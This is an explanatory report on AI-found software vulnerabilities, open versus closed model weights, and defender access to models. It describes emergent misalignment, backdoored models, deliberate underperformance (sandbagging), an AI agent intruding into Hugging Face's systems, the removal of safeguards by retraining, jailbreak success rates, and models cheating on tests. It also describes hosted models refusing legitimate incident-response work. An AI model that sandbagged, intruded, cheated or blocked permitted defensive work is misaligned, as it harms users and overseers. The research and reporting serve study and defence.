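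Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open source projects itself. It publishes running totals, and Coopersmith (2026) copied the early ones to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table compares them with the figures Anthropic (2026) gave in November, which also cover its other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
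| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The top row counts every suspected flaw the models reported. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the firms checked the most serious-looking ones first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "real" also includes duplicates, as well as bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The models also overrated the severity of many flaws. Of the 1,752 findings that they rated high or critical and that people had checked by May, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved that rating.

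Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which received reports without this checking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 34 that curl had published. Of these, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet decided on nine, so about three quarters of the reports it had decided on were wrong. Curl may not be typical, but its experience shows how much work the outside firms had been saving other maintainers.

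The number of repairs is also in dispute. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Part of the gap may come from the ledger's rules, which keep the details of a finding hidden until its disclosure period ends. Depending on the count, maintainers had patched between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck instead compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which gives less than 1%, but that total includes flaws that maintainers could hardly have fixed because nobody had reported them.

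In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data seemed "fishy". The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't been altered. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

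### Why repair fell behind

In May, Anthropic said that when maintainers repaired a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, they took two weeks on average. The project was only weeks old, so the average presumably leaves out most of the slow repairs. Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched by then. Most were still within the 90 days that its policy allows for a repair, Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released quietly, and the people who fix open source software were already overloaded.

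The 90 days had passed by the end of August for every report made by 22 May. Between May and November, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and some repairs go unannounced, but overload looks like the main explanation.

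Many open source projects have very few people to fix flaws. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) notes that some critical projects have a handful of unpaid maintainers or none. For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. A 2017 analysis of open source security fixes found that 7% failed to remove the flaw completely and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

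Companies that pay people to repair their own code have moved faster. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own software, while open source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Having paid staff who are responsible for the code probably matters more than whether outsiders can read it, since Firefox is open source and Mozilla repaired 271 flaws for one release.

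Duplicate reports waste much of maintainers' limited time. When many organisations scan the same public code with similar models, they find the same flaws. Akrites, an industry group that coordinates repairs, says a popular library can receive reports of the same vulnerability from five reporters in a single week, each describing it differently. VulnCheck cites an OpenSSL flaw that the security team AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

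Anthropic's ledger is poor evidence on this point. Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry that reports the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates and takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but flaws that others already knew about belong among the 419 withdrawn entries, along with findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons.

Attackers can read the same code. AWS writes that they also have equal access to powerful models, which makes finding flaws a race. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could use it to find flaws, but expected other companies to build similar models soon. Anderson's result, that tools which help both sides equally favour neither, depends on flaws being fixed as soon as they are found. When thousands of known flaws are still unfixed, defenders gain little from having found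 them, and attackers can use any they find themselves.

Publishing a fix starts another race, between attackers and the users who need to install it. Open source developers often add a fix to the public repository before they announce the vulnerability, and the 2017 analysis found that attackers who watch for such changes could gain a lead of weeks or months. InfoQ's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Protect Critical Open Source Software* reports that people can now sometimes generate attack code almost immediately after a patch becomes public. But a vice president at Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical patch.

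So far there is little sign of widespread attacks through the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck credited 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using two of them. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but published flaws are the most likely to have a patch, and the figure doesn't cover the thousands that are still secret.

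### Money and a shared response team

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. Linux Foundation (2026) says the money will help maintainers sort through reports of security flaws and fix the real ones. AWS, which contributed $2.5 million, also wants to filter out worthless reports generated with AI models, including models that several of the donors sell.

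The $12.5 million is small for the task. Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of bringing AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects, and even 100,000 projects would get only $125 each. Alpha-Omega will presumably concentrate on the most important projects, as it did with its earlier grants. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem and that overworked maintainers needed people and resources to help them process reports.

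Larger commitments followed, including a $5 billion project by Red Hat and IBM and a $50 million one by the security company Chainguard, according to TechTarget. Red Hat and IBM say theirs will involve 20,000 engineers. Both projects are meant to collect reports of flaws, sort them and produce tested patches. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits, and TNW (2026) reports that some of this will pay for patches and some for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs could do more than individual patches because they reduce the number of flaws to find.

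Anthropic's newest measure, OSS Scanner, may add to maintainers' work. Launched in October, it lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000, which it blamed on a shortage of people. Maintainers who opt in receive reports sooner, but they also take on the checking that outside firms used to do.

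The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to deal with both duplicates and missing maintainers. Its founding members include AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and several banks and telecoms companies. They share one security response team and one procedure for coordinated disclosure. A company that finds a flaw is supposed to bring it to this team, which confirms it privately and works with the project's maintainers on a patch. The maintainers hear from one partner instead of a dozen companies with conflicting fixes. The patch goes into the original project, so all its users can get it.

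If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will repair the latest version itself. Some open source developers heard that it would also take over projects that were too slow. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, corrected this on a security mailing list, saying that the rule applies only where there is no active maintainer. An exhausted volunteer who maintains a project alone would therefore get help and keep control, but could still delay fixes.

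Akrites is an open collaboration in that the code, the patch and eventually the explanation are public, but it keeps its findings confidential until a repair is ready. Under Swire's model, this kind of selective sharing is often preferable when details would greatly help both attackers and defenders.

The arrangement isn't new, and Heartbleed shows one of its problems. The internet company Cloudflare heard about the flaw and patched its servers before the public announcement, while Yahoo found out with everyone else and was still vulnerable that day. Akrites also promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them. That protects hospitals and power grids, but smaller users may have to wait, and they can't protect themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of. Anyone who broke into the response team's systems would also find a list of unrepaired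 flaws in some of the world's most widely used software.

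## What researchers and defenders gain from open model weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run the model, measure what happens inside it and change it. They have to learn about it through such experiments, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code or predict from them how the model will respond to an untried prompt.

In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers accepts that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its published parts, but still considers a fully open model, whose developer also documents the training data and code, much better than a closed one. sarahbmyers thinks weights alone allow little more than tinkering at the edges. That may be too dismissive, because researchers have learned a good deal by tinkering.

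### Measuring, retraining and repeating

A model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer predicts the next piece of text. Users of a hosted model normally see only the text, but someone with the weights can record the activations at every layer, compare them across thousands of prompts, and alter them while the model runs. If removing a pattern of activations also removes a behaviour, the pattern probably helps to cause that behaviour, a link that is hard to establish from outputs alone.

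Open weights also allow controlled retraining experiments. A researcher can train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change. Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they choose the method, can reject the data and keep the resulting weights.

The third gain is exact replication. Developers update and retire hosted models, so a result from one year may be impossible to check the next. Anyone who studied the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 had only days before OpenAI withdrew it. With published weights, another team can run the same model years later, though it also has to match the original software and settings.

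One line of research from 2025 used both kinds of access, which makes it easier to see what the weights added. In February, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The retrained model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers also found a weaker version of the effect in open-weight models.

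Researchers outside OpenAI needed open weights to explain emergent misalignment, though open weights weren't strictly needed to discover it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in three families of open-weight models by training them on bad advice about subjects such as medicine. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent in the earlier open-weight experiments. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, and even when the team trained only a single "rank-1 adapter", the smallest version of a common add-on that adjusts a model without changing its original weights.

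The same group then looked for the cause in the activations, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a retrained model's activations over its misaligned answers, did the same for its aligned answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from aligned towards misaligned. If **u** is that direction scaled to length 1, and **h** is the model's activations at some moment, the part of **h** that lies along **u** can be removed like this:

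**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **u**) **u**

With only two activations, **h** = (3, 4) and **u** = (1, 0) would give **h′** = (0, 4). A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same. When the researchers made this change throughout the model, most of the misalignment went away. More surprisingly, a direction taken from one model also worked on models they had trained on different harmful data, so the different kinds of bad advice seem to have caused much the same internal change.

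A closed developer can run this experiment on its own models, but open weights let outsiders run it too and check the results. However, the models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2026, and outsiders can't test whether the same direction exists in a closed model.

### Behaviour that inspection misses

Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to study because the retrained models show it often, but a backdoor is harder to find. Someone who controls part of a model's training can teach it to behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in a prompt, so testers who never type the phrase see nothing wrong. The attacker behind the xz backdoor had to hide instructions that a programmer could eventually read and understand, but a backdoor in a model is spread across weights that also produce the model's normal behavior.

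*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner that searches models for backdoor triggers. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise some of the examples that taught them the backdoor and to react to the trigger in an unusual way internally. It needs the model's files, so an outsider can use it on open-weight models but not on hosted ones. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. Backdoors with varied results, such as code that is insecure in a different way each time, are harder to detect, so a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

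Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute set up a contest to test inspection more generally and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* in December 2025. One team fine-tuned five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the outputs failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Simple classifiers applied to the activations were more promising, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could cause errors.

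Brief retraining worked best at bringing out the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But the same retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The second team's best methods relied on access to the models' insides, but the team still couldn't certify a model as honest.

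### The Hugging Face incident

Defenders can also benefit from open weights by running the model on their own machines, without studying the weights. The best-documented example comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

An AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems on 9 July 2026 and stayed active until 13 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agent's actions failed.

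The security team needed to put the events in order, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, extract signs of the intrusion to search for elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. It first gave the log to frontier models through their developers' services. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure didn't name the models, but Hugging Face's later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

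The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left its systems. Hugging Face closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later finding that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking ability.

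OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced refusals.

The refusals that held up the defenders were by design. On 30 June, nine days before the attack began, Anthropic had brought Fable back with stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests for harmful hacking help. The Stack quotes the company as explaining that it deliberately set them to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and that "a request has to look very clearly safe" to get through. A log full of attack commands doesn't look safe, even when the victim submits it.

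### What the incident supports

Some people drew broad conclusions from the incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models. The company was more restrained in its disclosure, writing that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

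Sacks has a point when the blocked help is easy to get elsewhere. Before bringing Fable back, Anthropic investigated a reported way around the model's safeguards that had gotten Fable to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so blocking Fable alone would have done little to stop an attacker. But this was a single vulnerability, and the argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

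Hugging Face's claim about speed compared AI analysis with the time such work usually takes, not GLM 5.2 with a closed model that complied with the requests. Opus might have been just as fast if it had complied. It's also unclear how much open weights contributed to catching the intruder. Forlini's report credits GLM 5.2 with detection as well as analysis, but the disclosure mentions it only in connection with the log and doesn't name the model that sorts the alerts.

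The privacy benefit depends more on having one's own model. The log referred to credentials that might still have worked, and sending them to another company during a break-in would have created a new risk. The team benefited because it could run the model locally and without an outside filter. The team's account doesn't mention anyone examining GLM 5.2's weights, or finding or repairing a flaw in them. A closed model would have worked equally well if Anthropic had let customers install Claude on their own servers with fewer restrictions. The incident is good evidence for the July letter's claim that defenders need access to capable models, but it doesn't support the letter's claim that open models are safer because many people can inspect them.

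It also raises the question of how far a security team can trust a model whose training it knows little about. Running the model on isolated machines can stop it from sending data out, but the model could still have a hidden tendency to leave certain events out of a timeline. There is no sign that GLM 5.2 did this, and Hugging Face had a check that most victims don't have, because OpenAI contributed to the later technical report. The disclosure advises other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Given the contest described above, vetting can show whether a model is good at reading logs, but not that it has no hidden behaviour.

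Running such a model also takes hardware and skill. One reader commented under the disclosure that Hugging Face has processors to spare, and asked whether a small company without an expensive server could do the same. Another replied, without citing a test, that four "sparks", presumably NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers, would be enough for GLM 5.2. A company can rent a server instead of buying the hardware, but then it has to trust the server's owner with its logs.

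### Verified access for defenders

A filter can't distinguish a victim from an attacker using only the text of a request, because both may send the same commands. It also needs information about the sender. Developers of closed models can therefore relax their safeguards for security teams whose identity and work they have checked, which is information sharing in Swire's terms.

The idea was already in use before the attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Hugging Face joined the program only after the incident. Approval from OpenAI wouldn't have unblocked Anthropic's models, but it might have given the team a hosted alternative.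 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had also been meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

Both companies have since given defenders more access. In August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, for uses including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, to people whose work includes testing attacks. Anthropic reorganised its programme in October. Its basic level, Defense Access, also covers incident response and malware analysis, while Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. A third level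 is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review applicants.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published test results by level of access. OpenAI measured how often its models answered advanced requests, such as those about developing attacks. Anthropic measured how often Claude Opus 5.5 completed simulated multi-stage operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

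| Level of access | OpenAI: advanced requests answered | Anthropic: operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| General users | 1.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Verified defenders (Daybreak Blue, Defense Access) | 2.0% | 4 of 50 |
| Verified attack testers (Daybreak Red, Red Team Access) | 95.0% | 34 of 50 |

The two tests aren't comparable with each other, but in both the basic level makes little difference and the next one makes a huge difference. Both tests measure carrying out attacks, which a company may reasonably want to block for someone who only needs to investigate one. Neither shows whether a basic account could submit thousands of recorded attack commands for analysis, which is what Hugging Face needed. Both companies' rules now allow this, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work while the company improves its filters.

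There is already good evidence that selected defenders can achieve a lot with closed models. Between April and July, members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic has merged into its programme, used Anthropic's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Delangue replies that open models are the fastest way to reach everyone else. OpenAI has also begun trying to reach them. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), it commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, and reports about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces so far. That could pay for a great deal of model use, but most of the world's organisations are not covered, and OpenAI aims for defenders to use up the subsidised access within six months.

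Defense Access still differs from a self-run model in some ways. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. That is quick for a background check, but Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems only three days after it ended. A team that applies after discovering an intruder may be waiting for most of the emergency. Setting up an open-weight model also takes time, so the team has to prepare in advance in both cases.

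The privacy problem is only partly solved. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme to watch for misuse. It makes exceptions for some organisations, and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI said in April that its more permissive models might come with limits for customers who want it to keep no data. Even if the provider kept no data, the customer would have to send its logs to a model it doesn't control, which Hugging Face avoided.

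Most importantly, the developer still controls access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at will, and events outside Anthropic's control can have the same effect. If the attack on Hugging Face had come a few weeks earlier, during the export-control dispute, nobody could have used Fable, even with approval. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they exclude some genuine defenders. A hospital in a country that Anthropic considers too risky can still be attacked, and an open-weight model may be the only capable one it can use to analyse its logs.

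## The case against releasing capable model weights

Hospitals and criminals alike can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Critics of open release argue that once a model can give attackers serious help, publishing its weights means permanently giving up the main ways to limit the harm, before anyone knows how much there will be. They rarely deny that published weights also benefit defenders.

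### What a developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this argument in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that hosts its own model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when people find ways around them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. Open release permanently ends all of these options. AISI also sees value in open weights. Some of its own research depends on them, and it lists as a benefit that no provider can change or discontinue a model people rely on, which follows from the same irreversibility.

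Being able to withdraw a model matters most when the developer has misjudged it. Suppose a model helps attackers in a way that no test predicted, and people notice two months after release. If the model is closed, the developer can end the harm then. If the weights are open, the harm continues until defences improve enough to make the model useless to attackers, which might be two years after release. At a constant rate of harm, the open release would do twelve times as much damage. These numbers are illustrative, but this difference in harm is why critics want more evidence before an open release than before a closed one. The opposite mistake, keeping a safe model closed for too long, is easier to correct because the developer can still publish the weights, though people who needed the model earlier will have gone without it.

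The developer also can't see what people do with a model once its weights are released. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that keeps asking for attack code, ban the user and learn from the attempt. Nobody can do this for copies on private machines, so what the public knows about the misuse of open weights comes mostly from people who investigate attacks. For example, Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety.

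The safeguards that remain are in the weights, mainly trained refusals, and further training can remove them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Anthropic's researchers removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage.

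A test of an open model's refusals shows only how well they hold up against people who don't alter the weights. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But the model never refused when CAISI set it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a flaw). CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

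Z.AI can train a successor that refuses more requests, but this does not change the copies already in use. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

### Amodei's reply to the July letter

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the letter. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the signatories' assumptions that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He says that neither has to be true, and that the opposite seems at least as likely.

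The signatories have a point about safeguards, because outsiders can use open weights to study how safeguards fail. But anyone who runs an open model can switch off the safeguards that come out of this work. Much of the research also doesn't need the most capable weights. The open models in the studies of emergent misalignment had at most 32 billion parameters, so they are much less useful to an attacker than a frontier model.

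A tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 suggests that open models still lack good safeguards, which they might be expected to have by now if openness made safeguards much easier to develop. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads so that the model will follow them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The developers also differ in money and effort, so this isn't a clean comparison of open and closed models. In a different test, which measured how often models cheat to get a good score, two closed models from xAI and Google DeepMind cheated more than half the time.

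Amodei's main example of the difficulty facing defenders is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. He compares the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Scientists designed candidate vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took much longer. AI can speed up vaccine design more than it can speed up clinical trials or the vaccination of billions of people. Attackers could therefore benefit much more than defenders from the same model.

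Some defences work before an outbreak, such as the stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders that Petropoulos and colleagues recommend. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more generally that companies selling the ingredients of a weapon can stop attacks that a model's safeguards don't. But screening works only if attackers have to buy something from a company that screens, so its value depends heavily on whether Amodei is right about widely available materials.

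Attackers also need practical skill. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported in August 2025 that models fell far short of human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. That finding may no longer be very reassuring, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models are better than PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

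There is little public evidence about biological risk from the leading open models of 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, but its evaluation measured compliance and detail, not accuracy. Amodei's example is plausible, and he says that testing should settle such questions.

The balance is harder to judge in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue of Hugging Face saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The backlog of unpatched open source flaws supports Papadatos's view, at least for now.

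### Marginal risk

None of this means that every open release is dangerous. The usual test is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what is already available:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The last term isn't zero, because attackers already have textbooks, search engines, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards they can sometimes get around. If a certain kind of attack succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools and 12% with the new model, the release adds two percentage points to the success rate.

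Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. This is a sensible way to test open weights, since attackers can retrain them too. The retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as the retrained copies. OpenAI concluded that the release added little danger.

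Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that rises with each release, under its own rules and without outside oversight. If each release may add up to five percentage points of risk, ten releases that add three points each would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by 30 points. Measuring every release against a baseline from a fixed date would avoid this, but it would also hold later developers responsible for harm that earlier releases had already made possible.

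Which models the baseline includes matters as much as its date. Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one. That release would greatly help an attacker who had never got past the closed model's safeguards.

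### How far open models lag behind

How much risk a leading open model adds depends largely on how far it is behind the closed ones. Evaluators often measure this gap in months by comparing the open model's release date with that of a closed model that performs about as well. CAISI, for example, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, makes similar estimates from an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on Epoch's separate index for hacking.

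| Evaluator | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Leading models | Varied by task | 5–22 |
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
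| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The gap between open and closed models is clearly smaller than it was in 2024, but the 2026 figures don't show whether it is still shrinking. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

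A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models suddenly improve, as they did in spring 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could build attacks on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the leading American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average.

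The institutes also told Kimi K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real one could be much harder to attack. The institutes also noted that Kimi K3's safeguards never prevented it from attempting an attack.

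Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was far more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models, but had no confirmed successes on Irregular's harder set of problems.

GLM-5.3 then closed much of the gap. It built complete attacks on V8 in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Kumari, compared with 56 of 410 for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could be chance. Anthropic ran this test with different settings from the institutes', so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In another Anthropic experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

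*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

Open models are also cheap to run, so an attacker can afford to try more often. The evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks in late 2026. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

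The most capable closed models have meanwhile improved again. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed, although AISI had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier than intended. Even so, if open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability by about the middle of 2027.

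### Does keeping a model closed stop attackers?

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, thinks critics of open weights overrate a company's ability to revoke access to its models. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers.

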